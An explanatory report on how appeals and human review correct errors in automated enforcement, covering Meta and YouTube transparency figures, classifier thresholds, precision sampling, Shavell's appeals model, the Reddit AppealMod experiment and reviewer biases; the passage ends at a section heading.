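# Human Review and Appeals as Error Correction for Automated Enforcement

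## Automated enforcement, its steady errors and the appeals loop

Automated enforcement is the use of software to apply rules to people, accounts or content without a person deciding each case. Social media companies use it to remove posts and close accounts, payment firms use it to stop transfers, and some public authorities use similar systems to catch traffic offences. An action is any decision against someone, such as a removal, a ban or a fine. An action is wrong, or a false positive, if the operator's own rules did not justify it. A missed violation, or false negative, is a breach of the rules that the system did not act on. These definitions do not consider whether the rules are good, so a removal that correctly applies a foolish rule counts as right.

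According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), software made 19.3 million (81%) of the platform's 23.8 million removals of ordinary, unpaid content in the European Union between January and June 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses several kinds of automated tool. Rate limits stop accounts that act faster than a person plausibly would. Matching tools remove copies of items that Meta has already judged to break its rules and stored in what this report calls a matching bank. Machine-learning models assess material that nobody has reviewed before.

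Account bans are even more automated. Over the same six months, Facebook terminated 108.7 million accounts in the EU, 97% of them by software alone. A banned user loses everything in the account, including years of photographs and messages, so a wrong ban usually does more harm than a wrong removal.

Traffic cameras are a borderline case. In the Australian state of Victoria, roadside cameras photograph every passing vehicle, and image-recognition software searches the pictures for drivers using phones and people without seatbelts. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), an audit of the scheme by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO), reports that the cameras photographed 31.4 million vehicles between July 2023 and September 2025, and that the police issued 188,493 fines.

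### Review before an action and review after an appeal

The Victorian police do not let the software fine anyone. Staff working for Jenoptik, the contractor that runs the cameras, check each suspicious image in several stages. In the last stage two people judge it independently, and a team leader settles any disagreement. The police then make the final decision. Out of every 1,000 vehicles, VAGO found, the software passed 147 images to human reviewers, the reviewers passed 7 to the police, and the police issued 6 fines. People therefore discarded 141 of the 147 images, or 96%. (Some of those drivers may well have committed an offence, since staff also reject images that are too unclear to serve as evidence.)

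This review comes before an action, so the scheme is only partly automated. The software acts alone when it clears a driver. It deletes the image, so nobody can later find an offence it missed, except in pictures that officials retrieve to test its accuracy. In Queensland, too, an authorised officer looks at every image that the software flags, according to the Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*. Auditors there have treated this check as a safeguard for accuracy and fairness, but in the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) they also told the transport department to assess how well its safeguards work.

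On large platforms, software mostly acts first and a person looks at the case only if someone appeals, mainly because of the volume of cases. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its content decisions, reported in 2022 that Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. At that volume, even 99% accuracy would mean one million mistakes daily. Review capacity, the number of cases that human reviewers can decide in a given period, is far too small to check every attempt. If each reviewer decided one case a minute for eight hours, checking 100 million attempts would take more than 208,000 reviewers a day. Meta put its entire safety and security team at around 40,000 people in 2025.

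Meta reviews some posts before removing them, under a program called cross-check. When software flagged a post by a user on certain lists (business partners and government leaders, for example), the post stayed up until people had looked at it. The Oversight Board found that these decisions took more than five days on average, during which material that Meta had identified as breaking its rules remained visible. Choosing when to review is therefore partly a choice between letting violating material do harm while it awaits a reviewer and making wrongly sanctioned people wait for their appeals to be reviewed.

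The two can also coexist. A driver in Victoria who receives a fine after all those checks can still contest it in court.

### From action to repair

When review follows the action, errors are corrected in a loop. The system acts, and the operator sends the affected person a notice saying what happened and, ideally, why. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to state their reasons. The person may then appeal, which means asking the operator to look again. A reviewer examines the case and either upholds the action or undoes it. Undoing an action after an appeal is called a reversal, and it restores the post or account. The last step is repair, in which someone traces the reversal to its cause, such as an innocent photograph in a matching bank, and changes the system so that the same mistake stops recurring.

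The appeals loop can fail at several points. Meta (2024) wrote that it could not allow appeals for certain kinds of content, such as child sexual exploitation, although its EU figures for 2025 include 55,618 appeals in that category. Fixing a recurring error also requires someone to notice the pattern. After launching a tool, Meta monitors how many actions the tool takes, how many appeals follow and how often they succeed, and its engineers may investigate if the numbers look abnormal.

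The table shows three ratios that measure how much the appeals loop was used on Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025.

| Measure | Calculation | Content removals | Account terminations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal rate | appeals ÷ actions | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Overturn rate | reversals ÷ appeals decided | 34.9% | 22.7% |
| Reversal share | reversals ÷ all actions, appealed or not | 3.3% | 0.8% |

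The percentages are approximate because Meta publishes the number of appeals it received, not the number it decided, and because some of those appeals concern actions from earlier periods. Facebook's overturn rate for content is in line with the rate across platforms. The European Commission counted 165 million appealed moderation decisions since the DSA took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them.

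These ratios differ from the error rate, which is the share of all actions that were wrong. Precision is the share that were right, so the error rate equals one minus precision. An operator with 95% precision has a 5% error rate, no matter how many affected people appeal.

### Why the error rate holds steady

A classifier is a model that gives each item a score, often between 0 and 1, for how likely the item is to break a particular rule. The operator chooses a threshold, say 0.85. The system removes items that score at or above the threshold and leaves the others alone or sends some of them to a human reviewer.

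The trouble is that innocent and violating items overlap in their scores. Spammers post very often, but so do newspapers, and Meta has acknowledged that its spam classifier incorrectly flags some reputable publishers for exactly that reason. Wherever the operator puts the threshold, some innocent items will land above it and some violations below. The error rate at a threshold *t* is simply a fraction:

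error rate at *t* = innocent items scoring *t* or more ÷ all items scoring *t* or more

The threshold, the model and the mix of cases determine this fraction. While they stay put, so does the share of wrong actions.

A system that takes 1,000,000 actions a month at an error rate of 5% produces about 50,000 wrong actions a month, or 600,000 a year. If the errors were independent, the monthly count would vary little by chance. Its standard deviation would be √(1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 218, and it would fall between roughly 49,600 and 50,400 in 95% of months. Real counts vary more because errors cluster (one mistaken entry in a matching bank takes down every copy of a picture). Even so, the system makes errors continually while working as its designers intended.

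The number of errors can grow even when the error rate stays the same. If the system above doubled its actions to 2,000,000 a month and kept its 5% error rate, its wrong actions would also double, to 100,000 a month. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) makes the same point about the company's own enforcement, and adds that major events and coordinated attacks can temporarily increase both actions and mistakes.

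The mix of cases can also shift while the software stays the same. Meta's figures on the share of automatically removed Facebook content that it later restored suggest how much this might matter. In the first half of 2025, the share ranged from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. These shares also depend on how readily people appeal, so they are not error rates. But if error rates differ by roughly as much, a surge of posts in one language would change the overall error rate even if the model and threshold stayed the same.

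Operators generally know they are accepting some errors. Before Meta fully launches a new tool, it runs the tool in a mode that only logs what it would have done, and human reviewers assess its accuracy on current material. An operator can also declare an error budget, the highest error rate it will accept, in advance. Without one, it is hard to tell whether 50,000 wrong actions a month reflect a fault in the system or a level of error the operator had planned for.

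### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold restricts the system to the cases where it is most confident, so wrong actions fall and missed violations rise. Lowering it does the opposite. The table below uses invented numbers to extend the example to a platform where users post 1,300,000 violating items a month.

| Threshold | Actions | Wrong actions | Error rate | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
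| 0.95 | 600,000 | 12,000 | 2.0% | 712,000 |
| 0.85 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5.0% | 350,000 |
| 0.70 | 1,300,000 | 125,000 | 9.6% | 125,000 |

As the threshold drops, the system catches fewer additional violations for each additional mistake. Going from 0.95 to 0.85 catches 362,000 more violations and adds 38,000 wrong actions, or between nine and ten violations for each mistake. Going from 0.85 to 0.70 catches another 225,000 violations and adds 75,000 wrong actions, or three violations for each mistake. An operator might accept a three-to-one ratio for terrorist recruitment but not for mild profanity, so platforms tend to set thresholds separately for different policies.

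Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two of every ten content removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding its measures against large spam attacks. In early 2025, it raised the confidence its automated systems needed before removing content, switched off some systems that made too many mistakes, and in some cases required several layers of review. Mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis.

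The increase in views of prohibited content seems to have been small, at least as Meta measures it. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook (Meta's estimate of the share of content views that go to such material) rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed this partly to its effort to reduce mistakes and partly to users sharing more of it. Prevalence barely changed in most other categories. These figures don't isolate the effect of changing a threshold, because Meta changed several things at once. It also loosened some of its rules that January, which altered what counted as a wrong action.

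A better model eases the trade-off between wrong removals and missed violations because it pulls the scores of innocent and violating items further apart. Meta began rolling out more advanced AI moderation in March 2026. A company spokesperson has since said that the newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and catch 10% more violations, according to a *Guardian* report relayed by *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Both are real gains, but many errors remain. If human reviewers would have made 50,000 wrong removals in a month, 13% fewer leaves 43,500. Meta employees quoted in the same coverage said that the tools struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, a weakness that an average over all content could easily hide.

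### What Meta's precision figures measure

For years, outsiders had little evidence of how accurate enforcement was except appeals and reversals. Meta published its first global precision figures in December 2025, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Precision that quarter was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, meaning that about one removal in ten was wrong. At the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and around 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

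The company also presents the 2025 result more flatteringly, saying that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on the two platforms. This figure counts the same mistakes but divides them by everything users posted, hundreds of billions of items, nearly all of which were never candidates for removal. One in ten is the relevant figure for someone whose post has just been removed. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* uses Meta's data to put wrong removals in the third quarter of 2025 at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or more than 570,000 a day in total.

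Meta estimates the precision of its enforcement by having experts re-review a random sample of actions, whether or not anyone appealed them. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label each item in a sample of removed content as truly violating or not, and the company uses the violating share of the sample to estimate the share for all removals. Because a sample can be unrepresentative by chance, Meta calculates a 95% confidence interval. Labellers also make mistakes, so two people may review the same item, with a third to break a tie.

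Several features of the method affect how far one can lean on the result:

- The labellers apply Meta's rules as Meta understands them. An outside reader of the same rules might disagree.
- The measure covers "the majority" of enforcement actions against the Community Standards (Meta's content rules), but not all of them, and Meta is still extending it. Some of the movement between 2025 and 2026 could come from changes in coverage.
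- It covers removals by human reviewers as well as by software, so it is not a pure measure of automated enforcement.
- Meta defines it for content. It therefore gives no error rate for account bans.

The rise on Facebook, from "more than 90%" to "around 91%", is too small to interpret because both numbers are rounded. The change on Instagram looks more substantial.

An overall precision figure can also hide poor performance in one policy area. In a quarter, Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Suppose it made 300 million spam removals at 92% precision and 8 million violence removals at 70%. Overall precision would be 91.4%, barely below the figure for spam alone. When Meta counts wrong removals, it avoids this problem by estimating precision separately for each policy area, multiplying by the number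 of actions there and adding up the results. Where a category has too few samples for a reliable estimate, Meta uses the precision of the next broader group.

### Steady errors and bursts

The errors discussed so far occur at a steady rate, but others come in bursts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company's rate of mistakes stayed consistent through the last quarter of 2025, except for "a very brief period" when a bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals.

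A burst of this sort has a specific cause and start date, so engineers can find the faulty change, undo it and, with luck, restore everything it removed. The steady errors have no such starting point, because they come from the overlap in scores that the operator accepted when it chose the threshold. They are also likely to outnumber the burst errors over time. In the running example, the system takes 50,000 wrong actions a month, or about 1,670 a day. A bug that doubled this rate for three days would add about 5,000 wrong actions, while normal operation would produce 150,000 over the quarter.

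Yet a burst of mistakes is much easier to notice than a steady error rate. Meta's engineers look for abnormal numbers of actions, appeals and successful appeals, and a sudden doubling of mistakes tends to show up in all three, provided that people can appeal and do so quickly. A system that has been wrong 5% of the time since its launch produces no abnormal numbers, because its mistakes are part of the engineers' baseline.

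The system's own record does not show which actions were wrong. A typical log might hold the item, its score, the rule it supposedly broke and the time of removal. Suppose a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities of a violation, and it removes 1,000 posts that each scored 0.90. About 100 of those posts broke no rule, but nothing in the log distinguishes them from the rest. If some feature of the record reliably identified them, engineers could have built it into the classifier, and those posts would have scored lower. Identifying them takes information that the system did not have or did not use, such as a reader's knowledge of local slang or an author's explanation that the gun in a photograph is a film prop.

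Restorations provide some of that information. Meta publishes what it calls an automation overturn rate, the percentage of automatic actions that it later undid. Despite its name, this is close to the reversal share defined above. For Facebook and Instagram combined, it was 4.1% in the first half of 2025. Meta describes the number as only "directionally approximate", because not every restoration corrects an error and "not all errors are restored". In the EU alone, about 21.5 million of Facebook's content removals in those six months drew no appeal. A random audit can estimate how many of these were wrong, but it identifies only the mistakes in its sample. For nearly all the others, correction depends on whether the person affected appeals.

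## Which wrong decisions get appealed

Facebook's appeal rates in the EU, 9.5% for content removals and 3.5% for account terminations, do not measure the share of wrong actions that reached a reviewer, because many wrongly sanctioned people never appeal and many people who broke the rules do. The appeal rate would equal the error rate if everyone wrongly sanctioned appealed and nobody else did.

### Obstacles between the action and the queue

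Several obstacles can keep a wrong action from reaching a reviewer, and modest losses at each one add up. If a system took 50,000 wrong actions a month and seven obstacles each stopped a fifth of the cases that reached them, only about 10,500 cases would reach the queue (50,000 × 0.8⁷). The obstacles also change the mix of appeals, because they stop some kinds of people more often than others.

People have to know about an action before they can appeal it. If a platform closes someone's account, they will find out at the next login, but if it quietly shows their posts to fewer people, they may never notice. Without notices, the least visible sanctions therefore go unappealed. The DSA requires platforms to notify users in both situations, except for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means spam. Since the platform decides what counts as spam, a publisher whose posts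 a classifier wrongly flags as spam could lose them without receiving a notice.

Some enforcement actions cannot be appealed, so errors in them never reach the appeals queue, however serious they are. Public comments in the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first decision on a permanent account ban, suggest what some of those errors might be. The Board upheld the ban on an Instagram user who had posted images of a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. It also received more than 750 eligible comments, largely from people who had lost their own accounts. Many said Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation content when they had posted nothing like it, and many said they had no way to appeal. These people chose to write in, so their comments cannot show how common such bans are.

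When users must log in to appeal, those who have lost their accounts can't, so the appeals queue includes post removals but not account bans, the more severe penalty. Some commenters told the Oversight Board that they had opened new accounts just to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes support from an agent, and still got no meaningful help. Others said that Meta then closed the new accounts too, because banned users may not open them. Under the Board's principles for platforms, users who have lost an account should still be able to see the reasons and appeal. These principles are only guidance, because the Board treated the case as a pilot and made no formal recommendations.

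Facebook's low appeal rate for account terminations fits this explanation, since losing an account usually harms a person more than a content removal does. But many of the terminated accounts were probably fake, and a spammer can replace a fake account more easily than appeal its termination.

Appeal deadlines mostly exclude people who discover an enforcement action late, such as those who rarely open their accounts. Deadlines matter less in the EU, where the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain.

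A notice without a clear reason is a bigger problem. GFF, a German civil-liberties organisation, argued in a legal complaint against YouTube that users who do not know why the platform acted can hardly argue that it was wrong. Users may not take in a reason even when they are given one. In a pilot on the discussion site Reddit, described below, 11 of the 34 banned users who completed an appeal form said they did not know why moderators had banned them, although the ban message had told them. Users who do not know the reason cannot easily tell whether the decision was a mistake or enforced a rule they had never heard of. Whether they appeal will probably depend on how confident they are rather than on whether they did anything wrong.

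People are also more likely to appeal when more is at stake. Few will spend ten minutes defending a deleted comment, so minor errors often go unappealed and a larger share of appeals involve money. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) shows that YouTube reversed 247,357 decisions after complaints about ordinary content in the first half of 2025, and that most of them concerned restrictions on payments to creators. A study of YouTube's errors based on these reversals would therefore mainly cover errors that reduced creators' income.

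Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material, also takes actions that may not be worth contesting. It automatically makes a claim when an uploaded video matches a reference file from a copyright owner. Depending on the owner's settings, the claim can block the video, give the owner a share of its earnings or only provide viewing statistics. An uploader who earns nothing from a video has little reason to dispute a claim on its revenue. According to YouTube's copyright report for the first half of 2021, uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of claims but won about 60% of those disputes.

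Finally, people give up when they expect to lose. Commenters told the Oversight Board that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Users in the EU can take a failed complaint to an independent dispute body, but hardly any do. On its services other than Search, Google upheld about 3.2 million of its decisions after complaints in the first half of 2025, while outside bodies received 471 eligible disputes. These bodies took a median of 151 days to settle a YouTube case. The DSA does not make their rulings binding, and Google implemented none of those that went against it. One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes because the platform sent it no content, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. A user who knew this could reasonably stop after the first rejection, even with a strong case.

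### Shavell's sorting argument

Despite these losses, appeals could be an efficient way to find errors. The economist Steven Shavell made the classic argument for this, about courts, in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). Litigants often know things about their own cases that reveal a mistake. Shavell argued that an appeals process uses this information and requires the higher court to reconsider only some of the cases, so it may be a better use of resources than making every trial more careful. He used the same argument to explain why the disappointed party, rather than the higher court, starts an appeal.

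A simple inequality captures the reasoning. A person appeals if

*p* × *v* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of winning as the person sees it, *v* is the value of winning and *c* is the cost of appealing, including time and trouble. Suppose an account is worth €40 to its owner. A wrongly banned owner who sees a 60% chance of success expects to gain €24 from an appeal, and a rightly banned owner who sees a 10% chance expects to gain €4. If appealing costs the equivalent of €10, only the wronged owner appeals. If it costs €2, both do, and if it costs €30, neither does.

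Sorting can be useful even when it is much less clean than this. Suppose a system takes 50,000 wrong actions and 950,000 right ones. If 40% of the wronged people and 5% of the others appeal, reviewers receive 67,500 cases, of which 20,000 (about 30%) are mistakes. If they reviewed 67,500 actions chosen at random, they would find only about 3,375 mistakes. But most of the appealed decisions are still correct, and 30,000 mistakes are never appealed.

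The legal scholar Edward Schwartz questioned part of Shavell's model in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*. They disagreed about whether a judge may infer anything from the fact that someone appealed. If only wronged people appealed, a judge who knew this could reverse every decision without reviewing the case. Everyone would then have a reason to appeal, and appeals would no longer sort the wronged from the rest. In *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1996) restated the model, in which judges look only at what happened at trial, and did not accept that the criticism was a problem for it. For a platform, sorting users this way depends on a real review of each case.

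### Where the sorting breaks down

The argument assumes that wrongly penalized people see a better chance of winning an appeal than correctly penalized people do. Unclear rules weaken that assumption. The Oversight Board found that one Meta page said users may face a 30-day restriction on creating content after five strikes (recorded violations), while another put the threshold at ten. A user with seven strikes who reads both pages cannot tell whether such a restriction is a mistake.

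A poor review also makes it harder to separate the innocent from the guilty by who appeals. If an appeal runs the same material through the same classifier, both have almost no chance of winning, so making appeals more burdensome cannot separate them. The Oversight Board criticised this kind of appeal and called for human review of borderline cases.

Free appeals attract people with weak cases. Moderators of Reddit's r/pics, a picture-sharing community, received 6,543 appeals from people they had banned between April and December 2021, when appealing took a single message. They granted 846, or 12.9%. But even a free appeal takes attention and effort. Facebook users in the EU pay nothing to appeal, yet they left about nine in ten content removals unchallenged.

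Differences in stakes can even lead guilty people to appeal when innocent people don't. A fraudster who expects to earn €1,000 from an account gains €100 on average from an appeal with a 10% chance of success. An innocent person who values a deleted comment at €2 gains €1.20 on average from an appeal with a 60% chance of success. If appealing costs €10, only the fraudster appeals.

Reviewers also need to receive the information that makes appeals valuable. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not allow users to challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to EUbusiness, the problem was that users apparently could not explain why they disagreed or attach evidence. Someone who knew that the gun in a removed photograph was a film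 prop, for example, would have had no way to say so. The operator would still learn that the user objected, but not the reason, which a reviewer often needs to recognise the error.

Meta denied breaking the law and said it had already changed its appeals process, according to TechRepublic's *EU Accuses Meta and TikTok of Breaching Digital Rules* (2025). It later offered commitments, which the Commission made legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that Meta must add a text box for explanations and let users attach up to three files. Meta has four months to comply and avoided a fine, according to Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram*. The commitments cover only users in the EU. If many of them use the new options, appeals should become more informative but slower to review.

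Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argued that the threat of an appeal also improves first decisions, because adjudicators want to avoid provoking one. Automated enforcement largely loses this benefit because a classifier has no incentive to avoid appeals. The threat can influence only the people who train the classifier and set its threshold, and only if reversals have negative consequences for them.

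### The AppealMod experiment

If easy appeals attract too many weak cases, an obvious remedy is to make appealing a little harder. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) tested this in r/pics, a Reddit community with more than 29 million members. Banned users could appeal by messaging its volunteer moderators, who put far more work into investigating an appeal than most users put into writing one.

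The researchers built a bot that intercepted the first message, hid it from the moderators and sent the user a form. The form asked users to copy out the reason for the ban, explain the broken rule in their own words, describe their behaviour and reflect on what they might do differently. They also had to choose which of five sample comments the community should allow. Once a user submitted the form, the appeal appeared in the moderators' inbox with the answers attached, and a moderator decided it. Users who completed the form took a median of 4 minutes and 50 seconds.

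The experiment ran from April to August 2022. The researchers randomly assigned 880 appealing users to the form or to Reddit's existing process.

| | Existing process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals the moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals the moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals the moderators granted | 48 | 42 |

The form cut the moderators' queue by 70%, but they granted almost as many appeals as they did without it. It also deterred abusive users especially well. An automated text classifier rated the first messages of 57 people as toxic, and only 5 of those people completed the form.

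It may also have deterred sincere people, but that is harder to determine. Atreja and colleagues concluded that the people who gave up were either insincere or toxic, but their data do not establish that. Of the 311 users who abandoned their appeals, 259 had written nothing that the classifier flagged as toxic, and they accounted for two thirds of all the non-toxic appeals in the group. Some may have been spammers or people who never expected to succeed, as the paper suggests, but nobody checked whether their bans were justified.

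The numbers of successful appeals were similar, but too small to show whether the form reduced them. Moderators granted 11.0% of appeals under the existing process and 9.5% with the form. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of about 2.5 percentage points to a decrease of about 5.5, so the experiment cannot rule out that the form eliminated half of the successful appeals.

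The researchers also tested for sorting directly. They trained a model on the older r/pics appeals to predict from someone's first message whether moderators would grant the appeal. Each additional 10 percentage points in the predicted chance of success raised the odds of finishing the form by 40%. This is good evidence that Shavell's mechanism operates outside the courts, though it sorts imperfectly. The published coefficients imply that about 26% of people with almost no predicted chance would finish the form, against about 66% of people with an even chance, so about a third of these fairly promising appeals would never be completed.

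The totals could be similar despite a loss of this size if the form also improved the appeals of the people who completed it. That seems plausible, since moderators said the answers gave them useful context, and they responded to 80% of the appeals they saw in that group, compared with 60% in the other.

More basically, the result is hard to apply to wrong actions because the form is worded as if the user broke a rule. Moderators often granted a second chance to people who understood what they had done, so a granted appeal does not imply that the ban was a mistake. Someone who had done nothing wrong would have struggled to answer a question about how they might behave differently. A form designed to find errors would need a question about what the moderators got wrong, and it could affect innocent people quite differently.

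### Suspending people who complain too often

Platforms can also temporarily stop handling complaints from users who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, as the DSA provides. This reduces the number of bad appeals, but it blocks a valid appeal if the platform makes a mistake about the same user during the suspension.

The blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counted 1,654,304 such suspensions across large platforms in the second half of 2025. The 1,516,915 it listed for YouTube were most likely appeals about advertisements that Google did not process, rather than suspended people, and one advertiser could account for many of them. The post's conclusion that platforms suspend far more people for junk appeals than for junk reports is therefore probably wrong for YouTube. Google stated in its official report for the previous half-year that YouTube "does not restrict the ability of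 users to submit complaints", and a separate table listed 114,362 suspended appeals about advertisements on YouTube. The blog adds together a service's figures for ordinary content and advertisements when the service gives no overall total.

The thirteenfold rise from one half-year to the next is also hard to interpret. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) explains that platforms used a standard reporting template for the first time in the later period. Over the same two periods, the share of decided YouTube complaints that ended in a reversal fell from about 40%, counting advertisements, to 9.6%. A drop that large may well mean that Google changed what it counts.

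Google Shopping barred 40,355 EU users from complaining in the first half of 2025, while reversing its original decision in 73% of the complaints it resolved. Repeated unsuccessful complaints may be a good reason to ignore a particular merchant, but when most complaints succeed, the harm of ignoring a valid one is hard to dismiss.

### Who appeals less

Little direct evidence shows which groups of people are less likely to appeal wrong actions, but language is a likely factor. Atreja and colleagues acknowledged that their English form may have been harder for people with another first language, but they collected no demographic information and could not test this. Facebook reports restoration shares by language, but a low share could reflect either fewer mistakes or fewer appeals. To separate the two, researchers would need to audit a random sample of actions in each language and check how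 many of the confirmed mistakes were appealed.

Evidence on income and experience is similarly indirect. Google encourages creators who earn money on YouTube to use its complaint system when they think the software has made a mistake. These creators have a financial motive to complain and often have practice, both of which occasional uploaders lack. Personal connections can also help. In the Oversight Board's case, Meta acted on the threats only after the journalist had complained to employees she knew. Although she was complaining about missed violations rather than a wrong action, a banned user with a friend at Meta would have the same advantage.

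## How an appeal is reviewed, and how reviewers err

An appeal that reaches the queue gives the operator a second chance to decide the case. The outcome depends on the operator as well as the reviewer's judgment, because operators differ in what they show reviewers, which version of a rule they apply and how readily they let reviewers overrule the first decision.

### The steps of a review

The reviewer needs the removed post and often the account's history, the rule the post supposedly broke and the user's explanation. If some of this is missing, even a competent reviewer can make the wrong decision. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from a professional association for trust and safety staff, calls these technical errors, in which the decision fits the available information but the information is incomplete.

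Rules also change. Meta loosened some of its rules in January 2025, so a post that it correctly removed in December might have been allowed by February. The outcome of an appeal would then depend on whether the reviewer applied the old rule or the new one.

The standard of review determines how much weight the first decision carries. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report on how US government agencies check their own rulings, called this a central question that agencies often gloss over. A reviewer can decide the case afresh or reverse only clear mistakes. Suppose a joke was removed as a threat, and six out of ten competent reviewers would read it that way. The author has a 40% chance of getting it restored if the reviewer decides afresh, but almost none if the reviewer reverses only clear mistakes.

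Operators must also decide whether to accept new evidence on appeal. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputed benefits for US veterans, lets them choose a hearing, a written review with new evidence or a written review of the existing file, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony to Congress for the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

Choosing a reviewer involves a trade-off between expertise and independence. Ho, Marcus and Ray warned that insiders know the rules better than outsiders but may be more hesitant to contradict colleagues or superiors. When software made the first decision, the reviewer doesn't have to contradict a colleague, but may still work for managers who want the software to look accurate.

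Finally, someone records the result. Ho, Marcus and Ray recommended storing who decided the case and who assisted, its history, the issues it raised, the outcome and the result of any later appeal. For automated enforcement, the record should also include the versions of the model and the rule. In the EU, Article 20 of the DSA (reproduced online by the law firm Hannes Snellman) also requires the platform to send the user a reasoned decision and mention the option of going to an outside body.

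### Reversals that do not admit a mistake

A restored post does not always mean that the removal was wrong. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by Meta staff, counts a reversal as a genuine concession only if the reviewer had the same evidence and context as the first decision-maker, applied the same version of the rule and was no more lenient. Many reversals do not meet all of these conditions.

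| Reason for the reversal | Example | Was the removal wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Admission of error | A nudity classifier removed a breast cancer awareness post that the rules allowed | Yes |
| New evidence | The user proves that the gun in a photograph is a film prop | Yes, but the evidence was not available to the system |
| Changed rule | The operator has since legalised the joke on its platform | No |
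| Goodwill | The operator gives someone who broke a rule a second chance | No |

Reversals that correct an error need different fixes from reversals based on new evidence. Retraining might help a classifier recognise medical pictures, but it cannot supply facts that only the user knows. A goodwill reversal leaves engineers nothing to fix, and if they label it as a mistake in the training data, the classifier will learn to allow violations.

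Operators often cannot tell these cases apart afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues warned that tables of restored content with incomplete reasons can mix successful appeals with restorations that the law required or that followed the withdrawal of a faulty classifier. They proposed measuring how many granted appeals were genuine concessions by having reviewers apply the original standard to a sample without knowing the outcome. The share of concessions affects any estimate of the error rate based on reversals.

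### Upholding a wrong action and reversing a right one

Reviewers uphold some wrong actions and reverse some correct ones. In the earlier example, 20,000 of the 67,500 appeals concern wrong actions. If reviewers misjudge 10% of cases of either kind, they will uphold 2,000 wrong actions and reverse 4,750 correct ones. The second number is larger only because most of the appeals come from people who did break the rules.

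Wrongly upheld actions are harder to discover than wrongly reversed ones. A wrongly restored post is visible again and somebody may report it, whereas a wrongly upheld case closes with two decisions in agreement. Checks on reviewers can have the same bias. According to GovForum's (2026) digest of an inspector general's report on US veterans' claims, a second specialist checked quality reviews in which the first had cited an error. This could catch unjustified criticism but was inadequate for finding errors the first specialist had missed. Similarly, re-reviewing only granted appeals can reveal wrongful reversals but not wrongly rejected appeals.

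Time pressure is one cause of error, although much of the evidence comes from reviewers' accounts of their own work. Ho, Marcus and Ray cited a 2008 survey in which 65% of US asylum officers said they had too little time to decide cases thoroughly. In 2013, the Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, capped its judges at 960 decisions a year in an effort to improve quality. The cap still allowed almost four decisions per working day. Time pressure probably favours whichever outcome takes less work. If upholding a removal takes one click and reversing it requires a written explanation, a hurried reviewer will tend to uphold.

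Reviewers may also defer to the software, which psychologists call automation bias. If the reviewers in the example accepted the software's verdict in 30% of cases and judged the rest as before, they would uphold 7,400 wrong actions instead of 2,000 and reverse 3,325 right ones instead of 4,750. The overturn rate would fall, which a manager could easily mistake for better enforcement.

No platform appears to have published a measurement of how strong this effect is among people who review appeals. A simple experiment would show the software's verdict to a random half of the reviewers, hide it from the others and compare their decisions on the same cases. People do not always defer to software, since staff reviewing Victorian traffic camera images discarded 96% of those the software passed to them. But those staff see mostly useless images and learn to expect them, while someone who reviews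 appeals against a classifier with 95% precision has more reason to trust it.

Mistakes that reviewers share are worse than random ones because adding reviewers does not remove them. TSPA gives the example of an office that did not receive a training update correctly, so a whole group of reviewers makes the same mistake. The software can make it too if its training data came from those reviewers. Suppose that 40% of the 20,000 wrong actions under appeal result from a rule that the reviewers also misread. They will uphold all 8,000 of these, plus 10% of the other 12,000, for a total of 9,200. A second reviewer with the same training would still uphold the 8,000.

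### The experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

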